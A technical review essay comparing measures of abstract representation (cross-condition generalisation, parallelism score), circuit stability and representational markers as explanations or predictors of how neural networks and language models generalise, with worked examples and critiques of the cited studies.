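The parallelism score needs no classifier. For each condition the researcher averages the activations to get a single point, then pairs every point in one group with a point in the other. Each pair i gives a coding direction

vᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the paired averages and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The score is the average cosine between these directions, taken over every two of them. With eight conditions there are four directions, and so six cosines to average. There are also 24 ways to pair the points, and Bernardi and colleagues report the highest score, because they did not want to assume in advance which pairing was right.

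Suppose a model has three activations and is tested with two prompt formats. In format A, unfavourable reviews sit at (0, 0, 0) and favourable ones at (1, 0, 0). In format B, they sit at (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The vector from unfavourable to favourable is (1, 0, 0) in both formats, so the parallelism score for sentiment is 1. A classifier trained on format A learns to check whether the first coordinate is above 0.5, so it also classifies both kinds of review correctly in format B.

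If the favourable reviews in format B move to (0, 1, 1), a probe trained on both formats still classifies every review correctly, for example by checking whether the first two coordinates add up to more than 0.5. But sentiment in format B then runs along (0, 1, 0), perpendicular to its direction in format A, so the parallelism score is 0. The classifier trained on format A labels every review in format B unfavourable and is right half the time. A classifier trained on format B is also right half the time on format A, so CCGP is 50%.

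The format stays abstract after the move. A classifier trained to tell the formats apart on unfavourable reviews alone will use the third coordinate, which also works for favourable reviews. A representation can therefore be abstract for one variable and not for another, so anyone claiming abstraction needs to specify the variable and the conditions.

CCGP and the parallelism score usually agree, but parallel directions don't guarantee transfer. Suppose format B puts unfavourable reviews at (2, 0, 1) and favourable ones at (3, 0, 1). The directions in the two formats are parallel, so the parallelism score is 1, but the classifier from format A labels everything in format B favourable because every first coordinate is above 0.5. Whether transfer appears to succeed or fail then depends on the metric. The classifier's accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC within format B is 1 because it still ranks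 favourable reviews above unfavourable ones.

Noise can also lower CCGP when the directions are parallel. Suppose reviews in each condition vary around the original positions, and the first and third coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The best linear classifier for format A uses the third coordinate to cancel noise in the first. It labels a review favourable if the first coordinate minus 0.9 times the third is above 0.5. Format B adds 1 to the third coordinate, so a typical favourable review there scores 0.1 and gets the wrong label. The parallelism score is still 1, because it uses only the average position of each condition. A researcher who reports both measures can distinguish this case from one in which the directions differ.

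### Factorised and mixed codes

In the original arrangement, the four points form a square, with sentiment along one side and format along the other. Bernardi and colleagues call this a factorised representation. Machine-learning researchers often call it disentangled, and some look for neurons that each encode one variable. CCGP and the parallelism score do not require such neurons. Rotating the square would mix sentiment and format in every neuron's activation but change neither score.

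A factorised code limits what a linear readout can do. Suppose that format B reverses the meaning of its labels, so the model has to answer "positive" to favourable reviews in format A and to unfavourable ones in format B. These two points are at opposite corners of the square, and no linear classifier can get more than three of the four corners right. If the point for favourable reviews in format B moves to (0, 1, 1), the four points no longer lie in a plane, and a linear classifier can separate them into any two groups. Bernardi and colleagues measure this flexibility by shattering dimensionality, a linear decoder's average accuracy over all balanced splits. Codes that mix the variables in many dimensions score high on it, but a readout trained on them in one condition transfers poorly to another.

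The two properties can coexist to some extent. If the favourable reviews in format B move only to (1, 0.5, 1), the square bends slightly. Classifiers for sentiment and format still transfer in both directions, and a linear classifier can now also fit the reversed labels.

| Favourable reviews in format B at | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment probe trained on both formats | 100% | 100% | 100% |
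| Sentiment classifier trained on one format, tested on the other | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Parallelism score for sentiment | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Best linear accuracy with reversed labels | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The drawback of the bent square is that it separates the reversed labels by a narrow margin. The gap between the two groups is about 0.24, compared with 1 for sentiment, so modest noise would close it.

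Bernardi and colleagues found this sort of compromise in the monkeys' brains. Before the neurons responded to the image, CCGP for context and value was above chance in all three areas, and shattering dimensionality was 0.70 to 0.75. Simulated factorised codes with the same CCGP had clearly lower shattering dimensionality. A small neural network gave a similar result after it was trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Only those two of the 35 possible splits of the digits had a CCGP above the null range, although an ordinary classifier was close to perfect on all 35.

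Training a network to report a variable thus seems to make that variable abstract. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, examined when this happens. They scrambled five underlying variables into a code with about 190 dimensions. A classifier could learn distinctions from this code, but the distinctions transferred poorly. Johnston and Fusi then trained networks on the code to do several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the space of the five variables with a randomly placed flat boundary.

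One way to measure abstraction is to train a classifier on a new distinction using one half of the space and test it on the other half. In one study, the representation of a network trained on a single task collapsed onto one line, which kept little information beyond the task's answer. When the network was trained on eight tasks, the classifier's accuracy on the held-out half exceeded 90%. A stricter test uses linear regression to predict a variable's exact value in the held-out half. With nine training tasks, the regression explained over 80% of the variance.

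Johnston and Fusi explain the result by counting dimensions. In a simplified version of their network, the output is W r(x), where r(x) is the representation of input x and W is a matrix of weights. The correct answers are sign(Ax), where each row of A defines one task. The network can produce these answers only if sign(Ax) can be computed linearly from r(x). With P tasks on D variables, the answers vary along roughly min(P, D) directions, because tasks with flat boundaries through the same few variables have correlated answers. Training strengthens these shared directions, and once there are more tasks than variables, the directions span the variables.

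If the argument is right, tasks without shared structure should not produce an abstract code. To test this, Johnston and Fusi cut each variable's range into two or three intervals, which divides the space into 32 or 243 cells, and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. Networks trained only on these random tasks did not develop an abstract code for the five variables. But when a network learned 15 flat-boundary tasks together with more than 45 random ones, its representation remained strongly abstract. The number of tasks therefore matters less than whether enough of them depend on the same variables in a simple way. Predicting text plausibly involves many tasks of that kind, which is a reason to look for abstract codes in language models. But Johnston and Fusi studied small networks with yes-or-no outputs, so their result is not direct evidence that language models have such codes.

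### What the measures take for granted

Both measures depend on the conditions the experimenter chose. Bernardi and colleagues tested all 35 splits to avoid favouring the variables they expected to find, but every split still used their eight conditions. Adding one more binary variable would give 16 conditions, with 6,435 balanced splits and 40,320 ways to pair the points within each. Nobody can test every way film reviews differ, and a high CCGP for sentiment across two prompt formats does not show that a sentiment decoder would work on sarcastic reviews.

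The held-out conditions are new to the classifier but usually familiar to the animal or model. The monkeys, for example, had seen all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that transfer to conditions the classifier has not seen is a good proxy for transfer to conditions the animal has not seen, as long as these are not too different. This is a large assumption for a language model, because CCGP measures how well a newly trained readout would transfer, while out-of-distribution accuracy also depends on what the model's later layers do with an unfamiliar input.

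CCGP also assumes that the readout is linear and stays fixed, so it can be at chance even when a simple rotation would align the ways two conditions encode a variable. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a case where the direction of the code reversed. A classifier learned to tell from brain activity whether people were on the left or right of a screen. It was 73% accurate for the position of the prey they had chosen and 32% accurate for the prey they had not chosen. Both results were far outside the null range, so the 32% score reflects a consistent code with left and right swapped. The two scores average about 53%, which looks like chance. Because an average CCGP near 50% can hide strong transfer in opposite directions, it is worth reporting each condition's results separately.

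### Why a two-dimensional plot measures neither property

Papers often illustrate representations with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a flat plot. It converts the distances around each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, then arranges the points on the plot to match those probabilities as closely as possible. This mainly keeps close neighbours together, so the distances and directions between separate clusters on the plot mean little, but abstraction depends on those directions. If each condition in the review example were a tight cloud of points, t-SNE would show four clusters both for the square and for the version with a parallelism score of 0.

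Comparing t-SNE plots made before and after a change of prompt doesn't measure stability, because separate runs have no common axes and the layout depends on the random starting positions and the neighbourhood-size setting. A cluster may move across the page when the activations have hardly changed.

Looking for clusters can also miss abstraction. Bernardi and colleagues found that context was abstract in all three areas with CCGP and the parallelism score, but that an analysis based only on clustering would have identified it as abstract only in the hippocampus. In the square, favourable reviews in one format are as far from favourable reviews in the other format as they are from unfavourable reviews in their own, so the reviews don't cluster by sentiment even though sentiment transfers perfectly between formats.

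Plots that project the points onto a few straight axes are easier to interpret, but the choice of axes can create the pattern. Zeng and Wang drew three-dimensional plots with one axis along the difference between the average representations of the two contexts, which guarantees that the averages look separate. They used these plots only as illustrations and calculated their scores separately. The review example shows why separate scores are necessary. If favourable reviews in format B are at (0, 1, 1), plotting the sum of the first two coordinates against the third puts the four points at the corners of a square, but the classifier from format A still gets half of format B wrong.

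## First view: stable and abstract features are why models generalise

On the first view, a model handles unfamiliar inputs well because it encodes a rule separately from the examples it has seen and uses one procedure for the whole task. Zeng and Wang illustrate a separate rule with a person who moves from Windows to a Mac, where the mouse scrolls the other way. After a mistake or two, the person reverses direction in every program, including ones they have never opened on a Mac, because they treat the scrolling direction as a single fact.

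### The argument

A separate encoding would help a language model for the same reason it helps a probe tested in a new condition. If the model encodes the rule along the same direction for every item, its later layers can read the rule for a new item just as they do for familiar ones.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) makes a similar argument about procedures. Take the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. A model has finite capacity, so if it learned a different method for each string length, it would eventually reach a length for which it had no method. It would avoid this limit by applying one method to every length.

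These arguments show that abstract features and a single procedure would make generalisation easier, but not that trained models generalise this way or that no other way exists. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim for image models, arguing that a model can handle new combinations of familiar concepts only if it encodes the concepts linearly and along perpendicular directions. Even if this is right, such an encoding may not be sufficient. The paper warns that its experiments on synthetic data describe models trained in standard ways and do not guarantee that a model will generalise.

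There is also evidence that tidy overall geometry is not enough for a model to generalise. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) tested 26 image models on simple scenes in which a model must track which property belongs to which shape. Standard geometric measures, computed on a large collection of photographs, did not correlate significantly with performance on these scenes. This is evidence against using one overall score to identify the models that generalise, but it counts less against the first view, which concerns how a model encodes the particular variables that a task depends on.

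### A rule that reverses without warning

Zeng and Wang tested the view by giving language models a task with two hidden contexts. In each trial, the model receives one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. When the context switches, the correct answer reverses for all four words. The switches come without notice, after 15 to 32 trials, and a session has up to 320 trials.

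After a switch, a model that has memorised four separate answers will get each word wrong once, while a model that has learned that there are two contexts can reverse the other three answers after seeing one change. The trials that distinguish the two models are therefore those where one of the other three words appears for the first time since the switch. Zeng and Wang call these inference trials.

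The model receives the whole history as text, with one line per trial giving the word, the response and the outcome. According to the paper's main text, the model sees the results of its own choices, but according to the methods section, the history lists the correct response and reward for every past trial. If the methods section is accurate, the model can detect a switch from the new correct answer, which is easier than inferring it from a missing reward.

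Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions on each of 11 open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They kept a session only if the model scored significantly above chance on the trials just before each switch, which showed that it had learned the current answers. They pooled the first inference trial after every switch in the session. If accuracy on these trials was significantly above 50%, they labelled the session "inference-present", and otherwise "inference-absent".

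This is a strict cut-off for such short lists of trials. A session has 9 to 15 switches, so a model needs at least 8 correct out of 9, or 12 out of 15. A session with 11 out of 15 counts as inference-absent, although the model was probably not guessing. The base models passed in 16.2% of their sessions. Larger models passed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between size and the share of inference-present sessions. People passed more often than the models.

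In the inference-present sessions, the models' accuracy dropped almost to zero on the first trial after a switch and recovered to about 80% on the next, while people's recovered to over 90%. Zeng and Wang had selected these sessions for high accuracy on that second trial. The selection guarantees much of the match between the models' and people's curves, which Zeng and Wang take as a sign that people and models adapt in a similar way.

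### What changed inside the models

For each trial, Zeng and Wang collected activations from the middle layers, leaving out the first and last, just before the new word appeared and again after it appeared but before the model answered. They measured how well a classifier could read the context, both with ordinary decoding and on held-out conditions (CCGP), and computed the parallelism score. The last two rows of the table come from a separate analysis of whether the context code carried over from one pair of words to another.

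| Representation of context | Ordinary decoding | CCGP | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the word, inference absent | 0.895 | 0.884 | 0.598 |
| Before the word, inference present | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.702 |
| After the word, inference absent | 0.728 | 0.576 | 0.468 |
| After the word, inference present | 0.861 | 0.666 | 0.549 |
| Across words, inference absent | 0.788 | 0.754 | 0.407 |
| Across words, inference present | 0.862 | 0.850 | 0.495 |

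Every measure of context was higher in the inference-present sessions. Word identity was almost perfectly decodable in both groups, at about 0.99, so the difference was not a general improvement in how clearly the models encoded the task. After the word appeared, the increase was largest in the top third of the layers, where CCGP rose by 0.155.

This fits the first view, but a simpler explanation is that the models that inferred may have had more information about the context, however it was arranged. Ordinary decoding also rose with inference, and after the word appeared it rose by more than CCGP did (0.133 against 0.090). The analysis across words supports the first view slightly more, since CCGP rose by 0.096 and ordinary decoding by 0.074.

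The scores from before the word appeared are harder to reconcile with this view. Even in sessions without inference, CCGP for context was 0.884, so these models had an abstract code for the hidden rule but still failed to use it after a switch. One possible reply is that inference depends on how quickly the code changes after a single surprising line, which a session average barely measures. The scores average over correct trials from the whole session, and most of those come well after a switch, when several recent lines of text all indicate the same context.

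Model size is another possible explanation, because larger models inferred more often and context was also easier to decode from them. To test for significance, Zeng and Wang shuffled the labels "present" and "absent" across all the sessions, regardless of which model produced them, so a difference between large and small models could appear as a difference between sessions with and without inference. Comparing the two kinds of session within each model would remove this problem, but they don't report that comparison. They did find that, within sessions with inference, the context code was weaker on trials that the model got wrong, especially on the parallelism score. Model size is much less likely to explain that result.

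### The human benchmark

Zeng and Wang took the task and their way of sorting sessions from an experiment on people. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains. Courellis's doctoral thesis, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (2025), gives a full account. Seventeen patients saw pictures instead of made-up words and won 25 or 5 cents for a correct answer. Thirty-six of their 42 sessions passed the accuracy check, and these included recordings from 494 neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

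While the patient looked at a picture, a classifier could decode the context from these neurons better than chance only in sessions with inference, where CCGP was also above chance. None of the five other brain areas recorded showed a significant change in context decoding at that stage.

So far, this evidence has the same weakness as the result for language models, because information and abstraction rose together. But Courellis also analyses the pictures in pairs. Ordinary decoding of context averaged 0.63 without inference and 0.67 with it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.065), while CCGP and the parallelism score rose significantly (p = 0.012 and 0.015). The hippocampus already carried information about the context for each picture, and in the sessions with inference that information had a common direction across pictures, as the first view predicts. However, the evidence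 is thin, because four pictures make only six pairs, and a p-value of 0.065 is poor evidence that decoding stayed the same.

The timing is also suggestive, because on trials that a patient went on to get wrong, the context code was already missing in the second before the picture appeared. Both ordinary decoding and the parallelism score fell to chance then, so we again can't tell whether performance depends on how the information is arranged or only on whether it is present.

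Between the first and second sessions, the experimenters told every patient how the hidden contexts worked. Five patients began to infer only after this explanation, and an abstract code for context appeared in their hippocampus in the second session. Four others still did not infer and had no such code, although they had learned the individual answers well enough to be accurate on trials that did not require inference. Hearing the explanation was therefore not enough to produce the code. The experimenters did not alter the neurons' activity, so the recordings cannot show whether the code made inference possible or resulted from it.

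The language models only partly matched the patients. Before a picture appeared, the patients' hippocampus had an abstract code for context only in sessions with inference, whereas the models had a strong one in both kinds of session. Zeng and Wang suggest that this is because a model's input contains the whole history of the task. If so, the difficult step for a model may be applying the context to the new word, while for a person it may be working out and remembering the context.

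### Changing the geometry directly

To go beyond correlations, Zeng and Wang used LoRA to change the models in two ways. First, they fine-tuned the models on the text of complete sessions, with different made-up words from those in the evaluation. The models learned to predict the correct responses and outcomes. Training skipped the first trial after each switch, when the answer was impossible to predict.

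The share of inference-present sessions rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.77. The representation of context also became more abstract, with CCGP rising from 0.591 to 0.666 and parallelism from 0.481 to 0.638, although ordinary decoding rose too, from 0.750 to 0.869. Learning this task thus produces a more abstract representation of its hidden rule. It is unclear whether that representation improved the answers, because the training rewarded correct answers directly and could have improved them in some other way.

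The second intervention addresses this by never training the models to predict anything. Zeng and Wang sorted the activations into eight groups by context, correct response and outcome, and averaged each group. They then subtracted the average for one context from the average for the other, once for each of the four combinations of response and outcome. This gives four vectors, d₁ to d₄, each pointing from one context to the other. The training penalises every pair of them for pointing in different directions, with a loss of the form

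Σ (1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j,

and adds the same penalty for response and for outcome. This is close to training the model to have a high parallelism score.

The share of inference-present sessions rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, a little under half the gain from training on the task itself. Accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The effect depended on which layers the penalty applied to.

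| Layers with the penalty | Gain in accuracy on the first inference trial |
|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.048 (not significant) |
| Middle third | 0.166 |
| Upper third | 0.206 |
| All | 0.178 |

This is the best evidence from language models for the first view. The loss does not reward a model for producing the word "left" or "right", yet the models chose the correct word more often.

The loss, however, requires the researcher to know the hidden context of every trial, because the sorting into eight groups uses the true context and the correct response. Zeng and Wang nonetheless describe the method as needing no additional annotations. A model can make its activations differ consistently between the two contexts only if it infers from the history which context applies, so the penalty encourages it to learn exactly the inference the task requires. The labels may have taught the models the task's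 structure as well as a particular geometry, and either could explain the gain in inference.

Zeng and Wang do not report two controls that would help to separate these explanations. The first would train with the same penalty but shuffle the context labels, to show how much of the gain comes from further training on text of this kind. The second would use the correct labels to make context easy to decode, without requiring the directions to be parallel. If the second control improved inference just as much, parallel directions would not explain the gain.

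The study's only control is the comparison between layers. Models with the penalty on their lower layers trained on the same text with the same labels and improved very little, so the benefit of the labels depends on where they are applied. But the upper layers are closer to the output and already encode the context more clearly, so one would expect any training signal about the context to work better there. The study is a preprint, with blanks where some figure numbers should be, and its causal claim needs these controls before anyone relies on it.

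### Does the model reuse one procedure?

The other half of the first view is about a model's computation. A circuit is the part of that computation that matters for a given behaviour. Sun asks whether models have circuit stability, meaning that they use the same circuit for every version of a task.

The method treats the model as a network of components, mainly attention heads and feed-forward networks, joined by edges. An edge runs from one component to another whenever the second uses the first one's output. For gemma-2-2b, a model from Google with about two billion weights, this gives more than 79,000 edges. The importance of an edge e is

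c(e) = E[L(M₋ₑ(x), y) − L(M(x), y)],

where M is the model, M₋ₑ is the same model with edge e disrupted, L measures performance on input x with correct answer y, and E is the average over examples. To disrupt an edge, Sun replaces the signal it carries with the signal from a different example of the same kind. Doing this separately for every edge would take too long, so the study estimates the effects from the model's gradients. The full list of importance scores is the soft circuit. It is "soft" because each edge gets a number, whereas a traditional circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out.

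Sun compares two versions of a task by ranking the edges by importance in each and computing Spearman's correlation between the rankings. Stability is the average correlation between pairs of subtasks, or the lowest such average if there are several ways to divide the task. A model that used the same edges to the same degree for every subtask would score 1.

### Sixty-four kinds of addition

Sun divided the addition of two numbers into 64 subtasks by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. Each prompt gave gemma-2-2b three worked examples. Sun counted two subtasks as equivalent if their soft circuits correlated at 0.6 or more, and found roughly five families. In one family the numbers had equal length, and in another their lengths differed by one digit. The other three were problems with a longer first number, problems with a longer second number, and problems with a single-digit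 second number.

A model that had learned addition as a general rule should treat 12 + 34567 like 34567 + 12, but gemma-2-2b had different circuits and different accuracy for the two orders. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%, and the model generally did better when the longer number came first. Within a family of subtasks, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers grew, but it dropped steeply between neighbouring subtasks in different families, such as from adding two six-digit numbers to adding a six-digit number and a seven-digit one.

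The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks belong to one family, and 80% of the families that eventually appear do so between 0.58 and 0.79. A threshold of 0.6 lies near the start of that range, so a slightly higher one would have given more families. Sun also supports the five families with a t-SNE plot, but such plots are weak evidence of separate groups. The correlation among all the circuits at a threshold of 0.4 is arguably as interesting as the five families, because it suggests that the model has some shared mechanism for addition.

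Sun writes that the results indicate a "potential causal link" between unstable circuits and failures to generalise, but the evidence is correlational. Sun did not test whether making a circuit more stable improves accuracy, and gives no correlation coefficient between circuit similarity and the gaps in accuracy. Failing at a subtask could also be what makes the circuit unstable. The importance scores measure how much an edge affects the model's output, whether or not that output is right, so if a model cannot solve a subtask and guesses instead, different edges will score as important.

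A low correlation doesn't prove that two procedures differ, since separate sets of edges can carry out the same steps. Sun accepts this but argues that duplicate circuits are themselves a bad sign, because simpler explanations of the data tend to generalise better. That is a reasonable argument about which model to prefer, but the concession weakens the claim that circuit stability detects whether a model applies one rule.

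### When a different circuit is the right one

A second experiment tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on logical expressions made of "True", "False" and connecting words. If the only connecting word is "not", brackets never change the answer, so a model that has learned the notation could use the same circuit with or without them. phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits for the two forms, and adding brackets lowered its performance by 40% and often reversed its answer.

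Sun then added the word "and", so brackets could now change an expression's value. For example, "not True and False" is false, while "not (True and False)" is true. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits for expressions with and without brackets, but its accuracy was similar on both. Expressions that also contained "or" gave a similar result.

The same measurement therefore accompanied a large failure in one case and stable performance in the others. Sun had a principled reason to expect this, because brackets change the task only when there is more than one kind of connecting word, and concludes that more stability is not always better. But a researcher then has to know the correct rule before deciding whether a change of circuit is a warning. That is easy for addition and logic, but it is much harder to say which inputs a good model should treat alike in a task such as judging the tone of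 a review.

### Chain-of-thought and random subtasks

In the last experiment, Sun tried to raise circuit stability by changing the prompt. The models judged whether statements about sport were plausible, such as one in which the footballer Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown. Sun compared ordinary few-shot prompting, again with three examples, with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The models were Llama-3.1-8b, with over 1.5 million edges, and Gemma-2-9b, with over 720,000.

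These statements had no obvious subtasks, so Sun split them at random into five groups and compared the soft circuits of each pair of groups. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy and circuit stability in both models, and the increase in stability was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Sun suggests that writing out the steps lets a model break a problem into parts and reuse the same components for each.

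Random groups don't test that suggestion well. They contain the same mixture of statements, so there is no reason to expect a model to use a different procedure for each group. As Sun acknowledges, the comparison in effect measures how much the soft circuit varies from one sample of statements to another. Chain-of-thought could reduce this variation simply by making responses longer. Sun computed the circuits from the models' whole written responses, and averaging over more tokens should give steadier importance scores, and so a higher correlation between groups, even if the model reused nothing. Shortening the written steps to the length of the bare answers, or adding irrelevant text to the bare answers to match the length of the written steps, would show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

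## Second view: internal measurements need only predict failure

Zeng and Wang, and Sun, tried to explain why models generalise, but neither study established that the internal feature it measured was the cause. A researcher who only wants to predict failure may not need to know the cause. Chou and colleagues look for predictors they call markers, and compare their approach to cholesterol testing. A marker is a single number that predicts out-of-distribution performance and is computed from only the network and its in-distribution data. Accuracy on held-out in-distribution data is itself a marker, and the one developers usually rely on, so a new marker is useful only if it predicts better than accuracy does.

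### Prediction as the test of an interpretation

Chou and colleagues would rather find measurements that forecast failure first and look for the mechanism afterwards. They don't reject attempts to explain how a network works by studying its parts, but they object that several explanations may fit the same network, and that it is unclear how to get a practical warning out of any of them.

Li and colleagues base this view on instrumentalism, the position in the philosophy of science that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts what we observe rather than by whether the things it mentions really exist. Researchers often check an account of a model's internals by disabling a component and measuring the effect. Li and colleagues propose checking it on new inputs instead, because anyone who understands a model should be able to predict how it will behave on unseen data.

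*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why new inputs matter. A model translating English into Spanish has to give "the doctor" a gender, and it picks the masculine. Suppose that every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron is active whenever the model picks the masculine form. The neuron might represent the profession, in which case the model is biased, or it might only represent that the person is male. Both readings fit every training sentence, so telling them apart requires a different kind of sentence, such as one about a female doctor.

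Lee and colleagues want the prediction to come from an account of the mechanism, so they only partly agree with Chou and colleagues, who would use a marker even without such an account.

### Manifold capacity and its components

Chou and colleagues study image classifiers, using the activations in the layer just before the output. The activations for all the images of one class form a cloud of points, which they call the class's manifold. To measure how easy the manifolds are to separate, they project them onto a random n-dimensional subspace and check whether a flat boundary can still divide them. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest n for which a flat boundary can divide them at least half the time. Manifold capacity is P/N_crit, where P is the number of classes, so classes that are easy to separate have a high capacity.

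The critical number depends on three properties of the clouds:

N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the points of a class vary. R is the effective radius, the spread of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Both give more weight to the points that matter most for placing the boundary. For two classes, with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the formula gives an N_crit of about 11, and halving D halves N_crit.

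Ψ, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. When each class shrinks to a single point, R goes to zero and 1/R² grows without limit, so N_crit would fall to zero if nothing else changed. But separating two points still takes some dimensions, so Ψ must also fall towards zero. A low Ψ means that the network has compressed its classes beyond the point where compression helps to separate them.

Chou and colleagues found that a low dimension is a bad sign for new classes, even though it makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Their explanation is that a network with a low dimension and a low utility has specialised too much. If it maps every cat to nearly the same point, it has lost differences, such as the pattern of the coat, that could help to distinguish a leopard from a lion. Johnston and Fusi's single-task network, whose representation collapsed onto one line, is an extreme case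 of this.

Untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalise badly, so a high dimension suggests better generalisation only among networks that have already learned the familiar task about equally well.

### From ten classes to new ones

To look for markers, Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each architecture, they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), three random seeds and two training algorithms. Every network had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network's features and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise classes from either CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, or a subset of ImageNet, a much larger collection.

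Accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlated only weakly and inconsistently with accuracy on the new classes. Simple statistics, such as the share of active neurons or the average covariance between them, did no better. Effective dimension and utility correlated strongly with accuracy on the new classes across architectures, network sizes and both training algorithms, whether Chou and colleagues measured them on training or test images. Part of the contrast with CIFAR-10 accuracy comes from the design, because that accuracy barely varied between the networks and so couldn't explain much. But the design suits the practical question of how to choose between networks that look equally good.

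It is less clear that the more elaborate theory was necessary. Another strong predictor was the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λs are the variances of one class's points along their principal components. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the ratio is 10. It takes no account of where the boundary between classes lies, yet it also did well on every architecture. Chou and colleagues attribute the success of their markers to the way these focus on the classification task, but this result suggests that a plain count of directions does much of the work.

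How well the markers predict failure also depends on the kind of shift. Chou and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, fog, blocky pixels and other damage. The classes were unchanged, so the networks did not need a new classifier. On these images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not in every case, and the link between low dimension and failure did not hold. A developer using these markers therefore has to know whether to expect new classes or corrupted images of the same classes.

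### Choosing between published weights

The second test was more realistic. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers two sets of trained weights, v1 and v2, for many image architectures. The v2 weights are always more accurate on ImageNet because they were trained with newer methods. Chou and colleagues took 20 such pairs and measured dimension and utility on ImageNet images. If one set was higher on both measures by more than the combined standard errors, they predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then tested both sets, again with frozen features, on nine other tasks, including recognising flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

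They report that the markers were right 73.02% of the time and ImageNet accuracy 37.22% of the time. The first figure equals 92 of 126 cases, which covers the 14 architectures with a verdict in the published results (the text mentions 15). The second equals 67 of 180 cases, which covers all 20 architectures on all nine tasks. The two percentages therefore appear to describe different sets of cases.

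The published accuracies let us score both rules on the same 126 cases. Because v2 is always more accurate on ImageNet, choosing by accuracy means always choosing v2. The table also includes the opposite rule, always choosing v1, which requires no measurement. One case was a tie, and no rule gets credit for it.

| Architectures | Cases | Markers right | Accuracy right | "Always v1" right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
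| Eight RegNets | 72 | 58 | 14 | 58 |
| MobileNet, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50 | 27 | 22 | 12 | 15 |
| Three vision transformers | 27 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 126 | 92 (73%) | 40 (32%) | 85 (67%) |

On equal terms, accuracy does even worse than Chou and colleagues report. But a rule that is right only 32% of the time is easily beaten by its reverse, and always choosing v1 comes within seven cases of the markers. The markers also favoured v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures. Their whole lead comes from the other one, Wide ResNet-50, where they favoured v2 and were right on eight of the nine tasks.

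The cases without a verdict are more favourable to the markers. If the published 37.22% stands for 67 of 180, accuracy was right in half (27) of the 54 remaining cases. So v1 was better in 72% of cases when the markers favoured it, in about half when they gave no verdict, and in one of nine when they favoured v2. This is the order we would expect if the markers were informative. But the three groups contain 13, six and one architectures respectively, and eight of the 13 belong to a single family, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

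The markers did worst on the large vision transformers, which are image models built on the same design as language models. They were right on one of nine tasks for ViT-H/14 and four of nine for ViT-L/16. The ViT-L/16 result is especially hard to reconcile with the markers, because its effective dimension fell from 9.56 to 6.49 between the two sets of weights, the largest fall among the 14 architectures, yet the compressed version did better on most tasks. Unlike the other pairs, these two each compare a version that had only a linear classifier trained on ImageNet with one trained end to end, as the names of the weights indicate. Chou and colleagues discovered their rule by varying the training settings of small convolutional networks, so it may not apply to that comparison.

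The results also vary by task. For recognising breeds of cats and dogs, ImageNet accuracy was right for 11 of the 14 architectures, while the markers were right for only four. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so this task may be the most similar to the training data, which would fit the finding on corrupted images.

Chou and colleagues also tried other markers and pairs of markers, whose success rates ranged from 62% to 76%. Some did slightly better than dimension and utility together, but the team say they were not looking for a single best marker. They also fine-tuned whole networks on the flower and car tasks. v1 and v2 ended up at about the same accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first. The advantage the markers predict therefore applies mainly to people who use a network's features without fine-tuning them.

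### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Li and colleagues wanted to tell from attention on familiar strings alone which of their 270 parenthesis-classifying transformers had learned to count parentheses and which had learned to check nesting.

Each of these models gives its answer at an end-of-string marker, so Li and colleagues examined how much weight each attention head gives to every parenthesis from that position. A string breaks the nesting rule wherever the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones, as happens at the third symbol of "())(". A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold on its attention weights separates the violating positions from all the others, whichever group receives more attention. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

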